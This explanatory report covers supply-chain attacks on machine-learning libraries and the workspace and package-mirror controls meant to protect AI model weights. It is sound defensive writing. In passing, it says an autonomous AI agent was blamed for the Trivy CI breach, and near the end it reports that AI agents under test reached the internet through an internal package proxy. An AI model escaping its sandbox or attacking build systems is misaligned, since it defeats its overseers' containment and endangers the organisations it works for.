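# Managed research workspaces and curated package mirrors: what they stop and what they cost researchers

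## What are managed workspaces and package mirrors meant to stop?

Managed research workspaces and curated package mirrors are security controls for people who write and run software all day. A managed workspace is a computing environment that the employer sets up and controls, which may be a laptop with enforced settings, a temporary machine in a data centre, or a desktop that runs on a remote server. A package mirror is an internal server that fetches software packages from public sources, stores them and serves them to staff under the organisation's rules. Both exist because researchers need outside software to do their work, and intruders use that software to get in.

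At an AI developer, the most valuable thing to steal is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, first author on the research organisation RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), said that training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model that somebody else has trained costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model until its safeguards disappear.

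Model weights are hard to protect mainly because researchers need to use them. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's training clusters, which must protect unreleased weights from theft while giving researchers enough access to be productive.

### One researcher's day

Take Ruth, an invented researcher at an AI developer, who wants to find out whether a new training method improves a model.

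She opens her company laptop and logs in with a password and a hardware key. The login service returns an access token, a string of characters that her programs then send instead of a password. Tokens save her from logging in to every system separately, but anyone else with a copy can use them until they expire or somebody cancels them.

Next she opens a notebook, a document that mixes runnable code with its results, and needs a library she has never used. She types one command, and a few seconds later the library is on her machine. When her code works, she sends it to the team's shared repository, where a continuous integration (CI) server runs the tests. CI servers are automated machines that test, build and often publish software. They hold their own tokens, often powerful ones, because they have to fetch code and publish results unattended.

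In the afternoon Ruth submits her experiment to a GPU cluster, a large group of machines used to train and run models. The experiment has to load the weights, so she requests access to the storage that holds them. At OpenAI, as of 2024, more than one person had to approve such a request, and access expired after a set period. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

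A stranger who gets into Ruth's laptop in the morning can follow the same route to the same place.

### What happens when she installs a package

Ruth's command went to a package registry, a public service from which people install software libraries. Examples are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload a package to PyPI, which hosts nearly 640,000 of them according to *CHASE* (2026), a paper on dissecting malicious packages.

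Most libraries need other packages, called dependencies, to work. Ruth typed only one name, but an installer automatically fetches a package's dependencies, along with the dependencies of those dependencies. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites a count by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

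Installing a package can also run its code. The npm installer automatically executes any setup scripts that the package's author has included, before the user has used the library, and according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), those scripts have the user's full privileges. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare such a script, but the rest of a package's code runs as soon as Ruth loads the library. That code has the same rights, because an operating system normally gives a program the permissions of the person who started it. The program can open any file that Ruth can, including the files that hold her tokens.

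*Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) reports a survey in which supply-chain attacks (attacks that arrive through software the victim relies on) ranked first among developers' security concerns, with 467 mentions, or 78%. One respondent complained that many people run the install command with administrator rights, which gives the package's code control of the whole machine.

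*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* cites earlier research which found that developers mostly judge a dependency by its reputation and do not read its code. Reputation is a decent guard against look-alike packages with misspelt names, but not against a compromised release, which is a malicious version of a genuine, trusted library published through the project's own account or release process. *CHASE* recounts that in December 2024 attackers used a weakness in a CI service to put cryptocurrency-mining code into the official package for YOLO, a well-known and reputable object detector.

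### The intrusion chain

Getting onto a laptop is usually only the start of a break-in, so security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps. RAND uses the established term "cyber kill chain". Six stages cover what could happen to Ruth.

1. Entry: Ruth installs a compromised release, or one of its dependencies turns out to be one.
2. Running code: the setup script, or the library itself when she loads it, starts the attacker's program under her account.
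3. Stealing credentials: the program copies the passwords, keys and tokens that it finds in her files and settings.
4. Staying in place: the program arranges to start again after a reboot, so that deleting the package no longer removes the attacker.
5. Moving to other systems: the attacker uses Ruth's credentials to reach the CI server, the cluster and finally the storage that holds the weights.
6. Taking data out: the attacker copies the weights to a machine outside the company.

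The stages can overlap or come in a different order. In the attack on the LiteLLM library in March 2026, malware ran on install, gathered credentials and sent them out, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The fifth stage also does not have to start from Ruth's laptop, because a stolen token works from the attacker's own computer unless the system that accepts it checks which machine sent it.

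In the last stage, larger files are harder to get out. A token is short enough to send in a single web request, but the weights of a frontier model (one at or beyond the current state of the art) run to terabytes. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders because it makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Sending one terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. A limit on outgoing volume can therefore protect the weights, but not the credentials that give access to them.

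### The designs, and the laptop they try to avoid

The simplest defence is a fully locked-down laptop, on which Ruth can install nothing new until the IT department approves her request. This breaks the chain at the second stage, because unapproved programs can't start. It suits a payroll office well enough, but Ruth may try five libraries in an afternoon and keep one. If each request takes a day, she will try only one.

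Filing a ticket would not make Ruth perfectly safe. The person who handles it would probably look up the package's reputation, just as Ruth would have, and approving an average npm package means approving 79 others.

The alternatives are meant to break the chain somewhere else while leaving Ruth free to install and experiment. Several of them act on the install command to keep malware from getting in. An internal package mirror with an allowlist replaces the public registry and refuses any package that is not on the organisation's list. A release delay keeps each new version off the mirror until it has been public for a set time, such as a week, in the hope that somebody else finds any malware first. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package file, and a mirror can reject files that lack one. With a from-source rebuild, the organisation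 builds the package itself from the published source code instead of using the file the maintainers uploaded.

The rest assume that something bad may get in anyway. An ephemeral workspace is meant to stop an attacker from staying in place. It is a development environment that starts from a clean image for one session or task and is then deleted, along with anything the attacker left there. A virtual desktop runs on a remote server, close to the weights, and sends Ruth's laptop only an image of the screen, which makes it harder to take data out. Device trust grants access based on the identity and condition of the machine as well as the user's login, so a stolen token alone does not let an attacker move to other systems. Outbound restriction limits which outside addresses a machine may contact and how much it may send. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its research environment denied all outgoing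 traffic except to a short list of destinations.

The locked-down laptop stops a program from running once it has arrived, which none of these designs do, but it also takes away the freedom Ruth needs to do her job.

The designs can be compared by the stage of the chain they interrupt and by the friction they create. Friction means the time, interruptions and lost options that a control imposes on the people it covers. Losing ten minutes a day across 500 researchers adds up to about 83 working hours daily, or the full day of ten people. Lost options are harder to count because researchers don't report the experiments they skip. OpenAI indirectly acknowledges this friction by calling it vital in some cases to allow exceptions, with other controls to compensate.

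### RAND's five security levels

How much friction is worth accepting depends on who is attacking. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then defined a matching security level for each class, SL1 to SL5.

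| Level | Attackers it is meant to thwart | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
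| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

The definitions are cautious. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard state operations. One at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Each level also has a benchmark, a cumulative list of measures that RAND offers as a calibration aid, not a compliance standard.

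Higher security levels add more friction. At SL1 an organisation checks that software is reputable before using it, but a compromised release of reputable software passes that check. At SL2 the weights are kept only on servers, not laptops. At SL3 authorised people can reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder. SL4 adds strict allowlisting of applications, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and machines with as few points of attack as a Chromebook, a laptop that runs little more than a web browser. RAND says SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

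The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed most about the top two, especially about measures that reduce productivity. They argued heatedly over limits on outgoing data, which some considered incredibly useful and nearly painless, and others considered useless and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. RAND recorded both views without choosing between them.

The important step for Ruth is from SL2 to SL3, because SL2 does not address insider threats. An attacker who runs code under her account has an insider's access, and RAND notes that measures against insiders also work against outsiders who have taken over an employee's device. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of how the risk grows with the number of people who have access. If 50 people have full access to the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98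 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The same calculation applies to laptops if they are compromised independently, but a bad package release can reach all 50 in one morning.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied the RAND scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, so limits on data transfers won't contain them. Its experts rated software supply-chain compromise as feasible for every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000, because so much AI development relies on open-source packages that are easy to exploit. These ratings are expert judgement, not a count of incidents. Measures aimed at such attacks, including auditing dependencies and fixing the exact versions in use, first appear at the third level of the scale, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues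 also expect security to begin to constrain daily work. An organisation that stops at the second level to spare its researchers is therefore poorly defended against attacks that even the least capable attackers can carry out.

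## How do malicious releases of trusted machine-learning libraries happen?

According to PyPI, most malicious code there arrives as a new package, not in a release of an established library. People create 700 to 800 new projects on the site every day. Some of the malicious ones are typosquats, whose misspelt names resemble those of well-known libraries. Others have original names, and their uploaders share them in the hope that someone will install them. A researcher can avoid a typosquat by checking the name before installing.

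Checking a package's name doesn't protect a researcher from a compromised release, because the name is correct. It identifies the project but not who built the new version. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* adds that automated systems may let such a package through by default, and an allowlist that contains only names would do the same.

Trying a library out first offers little protection. When attackers compromised the training library PyTorch Lightning in April 2026, they left the genuine code in place, so the library still loaded and ran, according to Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026). Loading it also started the malware.

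### Stolen tokens and hijacked CI

Attackers can publish under a project's name by stealing its right to publish, or by getting the project's own servers to publish for them.

Publishing a release often requires only an API token. A maintainer creates one and stores it on the CI server, and the registry accepts uploads from anyone who presents it. An attacker who copies the token, or takes over the maintainer's account and creates a new one, can build a malicious version on their own computer and upload it directly. PyPI's tokens are long-lived, so if the project doesn't notice a theft, the thief can still use the token long afterward.

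In a CI hijack, the attacker may not need a token. A CI server follows a workflow, a file of instructions for what to do when, for example, somebody proposes a change to the code. If the attacker can influence something the workflow reads or runs, the server may build the attacker's code into the package and publish it as usual. PyPI warns maintainers about workflows that a stranger can trigger, particularly those that use text the stranger wrote, such as the title of a proposed change, as part of a command. It also warns about workflows that fetch an outside tool by a label that the tool's owner can move to different code.

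A malicious version uploaded directly to the registry has no matching activity in the project's repository, while one published through a hijacked CI server looks like an ordinary release. Because CI servers hold publishing tokens, an attacker who gets code running on one can also steal the token and upload directly from elsewhere.

PyPI counters token theft with Trusted Publishing. The CI server proves its identity to the registry for each release and receives a short-lived token, so there is no permanent token to steal. This does much less against an attacker who controls the CI server, because that server can still pass the identity check.

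### Ultralytics, December 2024

The attackers who put cryptocurrency-mining code into ultralytics, the YOLO package, used both routes within a few days. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists four malicious versions: 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

The attackers began with the project's continuous integration (CI) system, which ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Such services keep a cache of files from earlier runs so that each build doesn't have to fetch everything again. The attackers tampered with the cache, the build used the altered files, and the project's normal workflow published the result.

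Ultralytics had already adopted Trusted Publishing, but its workflow could still read an old, unrevoked API token. The attackers used that token to publish a second round of releases. PyPI staff could tell the rounds apart because the later uploads had no matching repository activity or provenance attestation.

*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious code installed a cryptocurrency miner called XMRig on victims' machines between 4 and 7 December. Mining is hard to hide, and *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) recounts that one user complained of a processor running at 100%. Another reported that the published code of version 8.3.41 didn't match the code on GitHub. The credential-stealing releases of 2026 gave victims fewer such clues, at least when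 the code worked as intended.

### Trivy, LiteLLM and Telnyx, March 2026

The next chain of attacks started with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their CI.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's CI to steal a powerful access token. The security vendor ARMO attributes this to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw, while Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) refers only to attackers. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new credentials as staff issued them.

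On 19 March the attacker came back. Projects usually run Trivy in their CI through a ready-made step, which they refer to by a version tag that the owner can point at different code. The attacker pointed 76 of the step's 77 tags at malicious code, so projects that hadn't changed anything ran it the next time their CI started. The attacker also published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. The code collected cloud credentials, tokens for Kubernetes clusters, Git credentials and SSH keys for logging in to remote machines. The altered CI step then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

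One of the projects that ran Trivy was LiteLLM, a library that lets a program talk to many companies' language models through a single interface. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three causes for what followed: LiteLLM had not fixed its CI to a specific version of Trivy, all the CI steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing releases were stored in that environment as permanent secrets. Trivy only needed to read the code, but this setup also let it read the publishing token.

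On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and then 1.82.8 straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's CI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They used a token obtained through a compromised CI step. Dholakia and Jaff confirmed that no malicious code had entered the project's main source code, so anyone who reviewed it on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

The malware searched for environment variables (settings that running programs can read, often including keys), SSH keys, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. In LiteLLM 1.82.7, it was in one component of the library. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. People could be affected without knowing they had the library, because tools such as AI agent frameworks can install it as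 a dependency.

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware crashed his machine. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* explains that the malware's startup file had accidentally set off a runaway chain of new processes. The malware might have gone unnoticed for longer if the attackers had tested it better. To slow the response, they used a compromised GitHub account to close the public warning and make 70 of the company's private repositories public, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

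Three days later, attackers compromised the Python library that connects programs to Telnyx's phone and messaging services. It isn't a machine-learning library, but the methods were the same. The attackers had stolen PyPI credentials and uploaded versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 outside the project's release pipeline, according to GitLab's *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc* (2026). Both versions carried credential-stealing code, but a typing error in the first stopped it from starting by itself, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. This time no crash revealed the malware. OSV credits researchers at Google and the security company Endor Labs with reporting it, and PyPI says that reports from people it trusts triggered an automatic quarantine, which blocks further downloads.

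### PyTorch Lightning, 30 April 2026

PyTorch Lightning handles the repetitive parts of training a neural network, so it runs on the machines where people train models. On 30 April attackers published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. The developer, Lightning AI, confirmed both in an advisory that OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces. The advisory lists the package as pytorch-lightning, but Snyk found that package clean and found the malware only under the library's newer name, lightning. A security team that searched its machines for only the advisory's name could have missed every infected one.

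The evidence points to a stolen token. Lightning AI's workflow published to PyPI with a long-lived token instead of Trusted Publishing, and GitHub had no tag, release or workflow run for 2.6.3. Version 2.6.2 had a tag from 19 March, according to Snyk, but the publishing step had failed, and on 20 April somebody complained that the release was missing. When a 2.6.2 finally appeared on PyPI, anybody waiting for it had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

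Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, found more signs that the attackers had bypassed the CI. The genuine workflow publishes three related packages within five seconds of each other, but only one of them received the malicious versions. The uploads also came from a newer version of Python than the one the project's servers had used in January. Costa cautions that the records fit the use of valid credentials outside the normal process but can't show whether the attackers got them from a leaked token, a maintainer's account or somebody's computer. Lightning AI was still investigating the cause when it last updated its advisory on 12 May.

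The code ran as soon as a program loaded the library. It collected GitHub and npm tokens, environment variables and credentials for the three big cloud providers. Sonatype found that it also targeted the services where companies store their secrets. It could immediately use some of what it collected to add files to the victim's GitHub repositories and publish infected versions of the victim's npm packages.

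Automated scanners flagged the releases within about 18 minutes, according to Snyk, but telling users took longer. Within an hour, people posted four warnings on the project's GitHub page, and pl-ghost, an account Lightning AI normally used for routine automated tasks, closed each one within 15 minutes. Peter van der Zee, an engineer at the security company Socket, posted three of the warnings, and in the last he told the maintainers that the attacker was closing them. LiteLLM's users had a similar experience in March. Ruth therefore can't assume a release is safe because its project page shows no open warnings.

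### LiteLLM again, and Microsoft's agent framework

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process by separating the CI steps, adding stronger checks before publication and, like Telnyx, adopting Trusted Publishing. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026, this time through the release pipeline.

According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attackers used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They used one to change the pipeline and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records of what had happened. Requiring a second person's approval can stop an attacker who has stolen one account, but these attackers had the second person's account too. LiteLLM believed they found the engineers' tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that the company had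 left open to the internet. It suspected, but had not confirmed, that they got into the server through a recently patched vulnerability.

The malicious code again ran whenever Python started, even if nobody loaded LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the code could also fetch further code from outside.

Less than a month later, on 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that three security companies, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, caught them. The attackers uploaded the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first, so the quarantine had not removed their ability to publish.

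### How one theft opened the next

PyPI describes a cycle. Malware in one package collects tokens from the people who install it, some of those people maintain packages of their own, and the attackers use their tokens to publish more malware. It continues for as long as it keeps producing credentials. Safety's *TeamPCP Strikes Again* traces the March attacks back in this way to the February breach of Trivy. (TeamPCP is the name of the criminal group that many researchers hold responsible.)

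Some links in the chain are less well established than others. On the day of the Lightning attack, for example, somebody also used credentials from a compromised developer account to publish a malicious version of intercom-client, a library from the customer-service company Intercom, according to GitLab's *GHSA-54pg-9963-v8vg* (2026). Intercom's *Investigation continues*, the company's running account of the incident, gives no source for the stolen credentials, so it doesn't confirm that an Intercom developer had installed Lightning that afternoon.

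| Where the attackers got the credentials | What they attacked next | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy's CI, late February | Trivy's releases, 19 March | Aqua Security found that some credentials still worked after its clean-up |
| LiteLLM's CI, through Trivy | LiteLLM, 24 March | Dholakia and Jaff and PyPI both blame Trivy |
| Disputed | Telnyx, 27 March | PyPI blames Trivy; Telnyx (2026) was still investigating |
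| Unknown | PyTorch Lightning, 30 April | Lightning AI had not established the cause by 12 May |
| A developer's account | Intercom, 30 April | Same day as Lightning, but no confirmed connection |
| Logs of LiteLLM's own server | LiteLLM, 21 October | LiteLLM's belief, with the investigation still open |

Researchers have also linked these attacks through their code. The Telnyx malware used an encryption key that had appeared in earlier TeamPCP attacks, and the Lightning malware contained a scrambling routine identical to one from several other attacks that spring. This shows that the attackers shared tools and may have been the same people, but it does not show that credentials stolen in one attack were used in the next. Security companies disagree about who attacked Lightning. Snyk reports that Wiz was highly confident that the same operator was behind the wider campaign, while Socket thought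 that a different group had used similar methods.

The best-supported links alone show why cleaning up after a theft is so hard. A maintainer has to find every credential that the malware could have reached, then replace them all before the attackers use one. Aqua, a security company, missed some. Few of the many firms that installed LiteLLM in March will have done better. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in that attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco, as Help Net Security reported in October.

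### Why machine-learning environments hold so many credentials

Ruth uses many services in her work, and nearly all of them require a key. Her datasets and saved models are in cloud storage, so she has cloud keys. She compares her model with other companies' models, so she also has a key from each provider, and a thief could use those keys to run models at her employer's expense. She has a token for submitting jobs to the cluster, another for downloading models from Hugging Face (a site where people share them), and the usual GitHub credentials for her code. For an AI developer, the cluster token may be the most dangerous credential to lose, because jobs on the cluster can load the model weights.

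The attackers know where developers keep their credentials. The malware in Microsoft's agent framework copied credential files for Hugging Face, Azure, Docker and Git. The October version of LiteLLM looked for the login files of AI coding assistants, including Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor.

Some machine-learning tools also gather keys in one place. LiteLLM needs a key for every model provider it connects to, which made it such a good target, according to Sonatype researchers quoted by Help Net Security in March. An organisation can also run LiteLLM as a shared server with the provider keys in a database, which the October malware tried to read.

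Keys can also be exposed by accident. LiteLLM found that the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response. If a LiteLLM server records responses, the token ends up in its logs, and LiteLLM suspects that this is how the October attackers got its engineers' tokens.

None of this is unique to machine learning. Web developers also have cloud keys and GitHub tokens, and the malicious Trivy code searched more than 50 file locations on some CI servers, whatever kind of software they were building. Machine-learning work gives attackers provider keys and cluster access to steal as well.

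Deleting every stored key from Ruth's laptop wouldn't fully solve the problem. Cloud machines and CI servers can often request a temporary token from the cloud provider, which grants it because it recognises the machine. Malware on that machine can make the same request. The agent-framework malware tried this with Microsoft's Azure cloud and with CI services, although StepSecurity cautioned that no service was confirmed to have issued a token. According to StepSecurity, changing the stored passwords and keys afterwards would not cancel any token that had been issued.

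## How does an internal package mirror decide what researchers can install?

An internal package mirror sits between a researcher's install command and the public registry. The installer's settings contain the mirror's address instead of PyPI's, so the researcher types the same command as before, but the employer decides which packages it can install.

### One install request

Artifactory, mirror software from the company JFrog, shows how this works. Suppose Ruth wants a library that nobody at her company has used before.

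1. Her installer sends the library's name to the mirror and requests a list of versions.
2. The mirror checks the name against its rules, which are patterns of names to include or exclude.
3. If the rules allow the library, the mirror looks for a stored copy of the file.
4. If it has no copy, it downloads the file from the public registry.
5. It stores the file with its hash, a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone altered the file.
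6. It sends the file to Ruth's installer, which reads the library's dependencies and repeats the process for each of them.

Artifactory fetches a file only when somebody requests it, so JFrog's *Remote Repositories* describes Artifactory as a proxy rather than a mirror, though people use both words. The next person who requests the file gets the stored copy, according to JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work*.

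Google Cloud notes that stored copies remain available when the public registry is down. However, Artifactory keeps files indefinitely by default, so if one researcher installs a compromised release an hour before PyPI removes it, the mirror may keep serving that version until an administrator deletes it. Checking the hash won't catch this, because it only confirms that the file is still the one the mirror downloaded.

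A mirror also records downloads, which JFrog's *Package and Repositories Use Cases* lists as a benefit. After the LiteLLM attack in March, a company with such a record could have looked up which machines had fetched the malicious versions instead of searching every laptop.

Ruth, or malicious code running under her account, could bypass the mirror's rules by changing the installer's settings back to PyPI, unless the company's network blocks direct downloads from the public registry. JFrog notes that a company can set up such a block.

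### Caches, blocklists and allowlists

By default, Artifactory's rules include every package and exclude none, so it acts as a pass-through cache. The cache saves time and keeps records but doesn't stop an attacker at the entry stage.

A mirror with a blocklist refuses the packages on the list and fetches everything else. Somebody has to discover the malware before an administrator can add it to the list, and by then PyPI has often blocked it too. The list is most useful for copies the mirror already holds.

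An allowlist of package names behaves very differently from an allowlist of names and exact versions.

| Type of mirror | Unknown package | New version of an approved package |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through cache | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| Blocklist | Fetches it unless it is on the list | Fetches it unless that version is on the list |
| Allowlist of names | Refuses it | Fetches it |
| Allowlist of names and versions | Refuses it | Refuses it until somebody approves it |

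A list of names stops typosquats and other newly invented packages, but not a compromised release of a package that is already on it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, demonstrates the stricter kind with boto3, its Python library. An administrator keeps approved versions in a staging repository and blocks downloads from outside. A developer who tries to install any other version gets an error.

A list like this would have blocked the malicious PyTorch Lightning releases on 30 April, but it would also have blocked an urgent security fix until somebody approved it. The reviewer would have had little evidence that the Lightning releases were malicious, because the package had a good reputation and the attackers were closing the public warnings. Much of the protection would have come from the wait, which a release delay can provide without a reviewer.

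The rules can also have gaps. Artifactory's patterns apply to ordinary users but not to administrators, so an administrator who tests a new rule from their own account may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. The patterns also don't protect the administrator's laptop, which is a more valuable target than Ruth's. For npm and Go packages, Artifactory has a separate list of outside addresses from which it may fetch dependencies, and JFrog's *Virtual Repositories* says that this list allows any address by default.

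### How a public package replaced an internal one

Most companies also write packages for their own use and keep them on an internal server. If an attacker learns the name of one, they can publish a malicious package with the same name on the public registry, an attack called dependency confusion. AWS says attackers typically choose a high version number so that installers treat the malicious package as the latest release.

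PyPA's *pip install*, the manual for Python's standard installer, explains that pip checks all its package sources and takes the best match, without giving any source priority.

The best-known case in machine learning involved PyTorch, the library that PyTorch Lightning is built on. Besides stable releases, PyTorch publishes nightly builds of its newest code. In December 2022, the Linux nightly build needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own package index (a server that lists packages for installers). Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. According to PyTorch, anyone who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

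The malicious code ran only if a program loaded torchtriton, which PyTorch did not do by default. When it ran, it copied environment variables, SSH keys, Git settings and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, but keys are far smaller.

PyTorch learned of the attack on the afternoon of 30 December. It removed the affected builds, renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. It told users to uninstall the package and clear pip's local cache. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. Victims could not check this, so they still had good reason to replace their keys.

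PyTorch said that PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's own index, but according to pip's manual, no source takes precedence. Either way, pip did not favour the source that PyTorch's users trusted.

### Putting trusted sources first

The defence is a source-priority rule, under which the installer or mirror takes a package from a trusted source if it exists there and ignores every other source, even one offering a higher version. Python's *PEP 766*, a proposal about how installers should handle several indexes, explains that choosing by version leaves no way to prefer a more trusted index.

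Astral, which makes the Python installer uv, made this rule uv's default and cites torchtriton as an example of what it prevents. A contributor to a Python forum thread, *Dependency notation including the index URL*, argued instead that pip's defaults are meant for casual users and that people who want strict control shouldn't point an installer at an uncurated public registry.

Google Cloud recommends setting the priority on the mirror because some installers don't let users control the search order. That way, the rule also doesn't depend on each laptop's settings.

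Search order alone doesn't keep out an attacker's package. Artifactory looks first at internal packages, then at its stored copies and finally at the public registry. But if Ruth requests the latest version of a package, Artifactory checks all of them and returns the newest, so she would still get an attacker's version 99. An administrator can prevent this by excluding internal names from public lookups. Artifactory also has a "Priority Resolution" setting, which makes it check other sources only when the priority sources don't have the package.

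AWS's mirror service, CodeArtifact, decides which new versions of a package to accept based on where the first version came from. AWS's *Editing package origin controls* gives the example of a team that has published versions 1.1 and 2.1 of an internal package. If somebody then publishes version 3.0 under the same name on the public registry, CodeArtifact won't fetch it. Packages added before about May 2022 don't have this protection unless an administrator turns it on. The protection also requires the internal package to arrive first, so AWS shows how to reserve a prefix, which prevents any package whose name begins with the company's name from coming from PyPI.

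A rule that only separates internal packages from public ones would not have stopped torchtriton, because Ruth's employer would have treated both versions, one from PyTorch's index and one from PyPI, as public. The mirror also has to rank PyTorch's index above PyPI for the packages that PyTorch hosts.

### What the rules cost machine-learning researchers

An allowlist also has to cover a package's dependencies. An average npm package brings in 79, so a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 13 hours per request. The reviewer will probably check only the requested package and approve the rest unexamined, which is faster but defeats much of the purpose of the review.

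Even an approved change may not work immediately. Azure Artifacts, Microsoft's mirror service, sometimes blocks public versions of internal packages, and Microsoft says changes to that setting can take up to three hours to take effect. Artifactory's delays are shorter. When PyPI doesn't have a file, Artifactory by default keeps returning "not found" for 30 minutes without checking again. For npm packages, it can use a stored list of versions for two hours, so a newly released fix may not appear.

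PyTorch comes in different builds for different hardware, and Astral says that users who need a particular build may have to install it from one of PyTorch's own indexes instead of PyPI. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Install PyTorch with uv* lists seven of these indexes, including one for CPUs, four for different versions of Nvidia's CUDA software, and one each for AMD and Intel hardware. A mirror that covers only PyPI can't supply these builds, so administrators have to add the indexes their researchers use and keep up as PyTorch adds more.

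The extra indexes can also clash with the source-priority rule. In an example from the guide *uv - How to install PyTorch*, a project needs version 2.4.4 or later of numpy, a basic numerical library, but PyTorch's index has numpy only up to version 2.4.3. uv finds numpy there, stops looking and reports that it can't satisfy the project's requirements. The guide's solution is the setting "unsafe-best-match", which makes uv choose by version again and so removes the protection against dependency confusion.

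A safer solution is to configure uv to use PyTorch's index only for the packages assigned to it. Ruth then has to assign every GPU package by name, and any she forgets will come from PyPI instead. With a deadline approaching, she will probably use whichever solution she finds first. If an administrator sets the source of each package once on the mirror, she doesn't have to find a solution herself.

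Researchers also modify other people's libraries. CodeArtifact normally blocks Ruth from publishing a patched copy of a public package under its original name, but someone with the right permissions can override the block.

A lot of research code never becomes a package, but pip can install it directly from sites such as GitHub. A package allowlist doesn't affect these installs because pip doesn't get the code from the package index. If the company blocks GitHub, Ruth can't reproduce the latest paper without help, but allowing it gives both her and an attacker a way around the mirror. Artifactory can also proxy Git repositories, but JFrog lists them among the types its Xray scanner can't check.

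### The mirror as a target

Hundreds of machines may install whatever the mirror sends them, some automatically. An attacker who controls the mirror can send a malicious file under an approved name and version, and the allowlist won't block it. If the mirror goes down, nobody can install anything that isn't already on their machine.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that AI agents it was testing had reached the internet through an internal package proxy.

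Between 27 July and 28 August 2026, JFrog published 43 security advisories for Artifactory, rating one flaw critical and 17 high in severity. It had published nine from the beginning of 2024 until then. The increase probably reflects closer scrutiny more than a sudden decline in the software.

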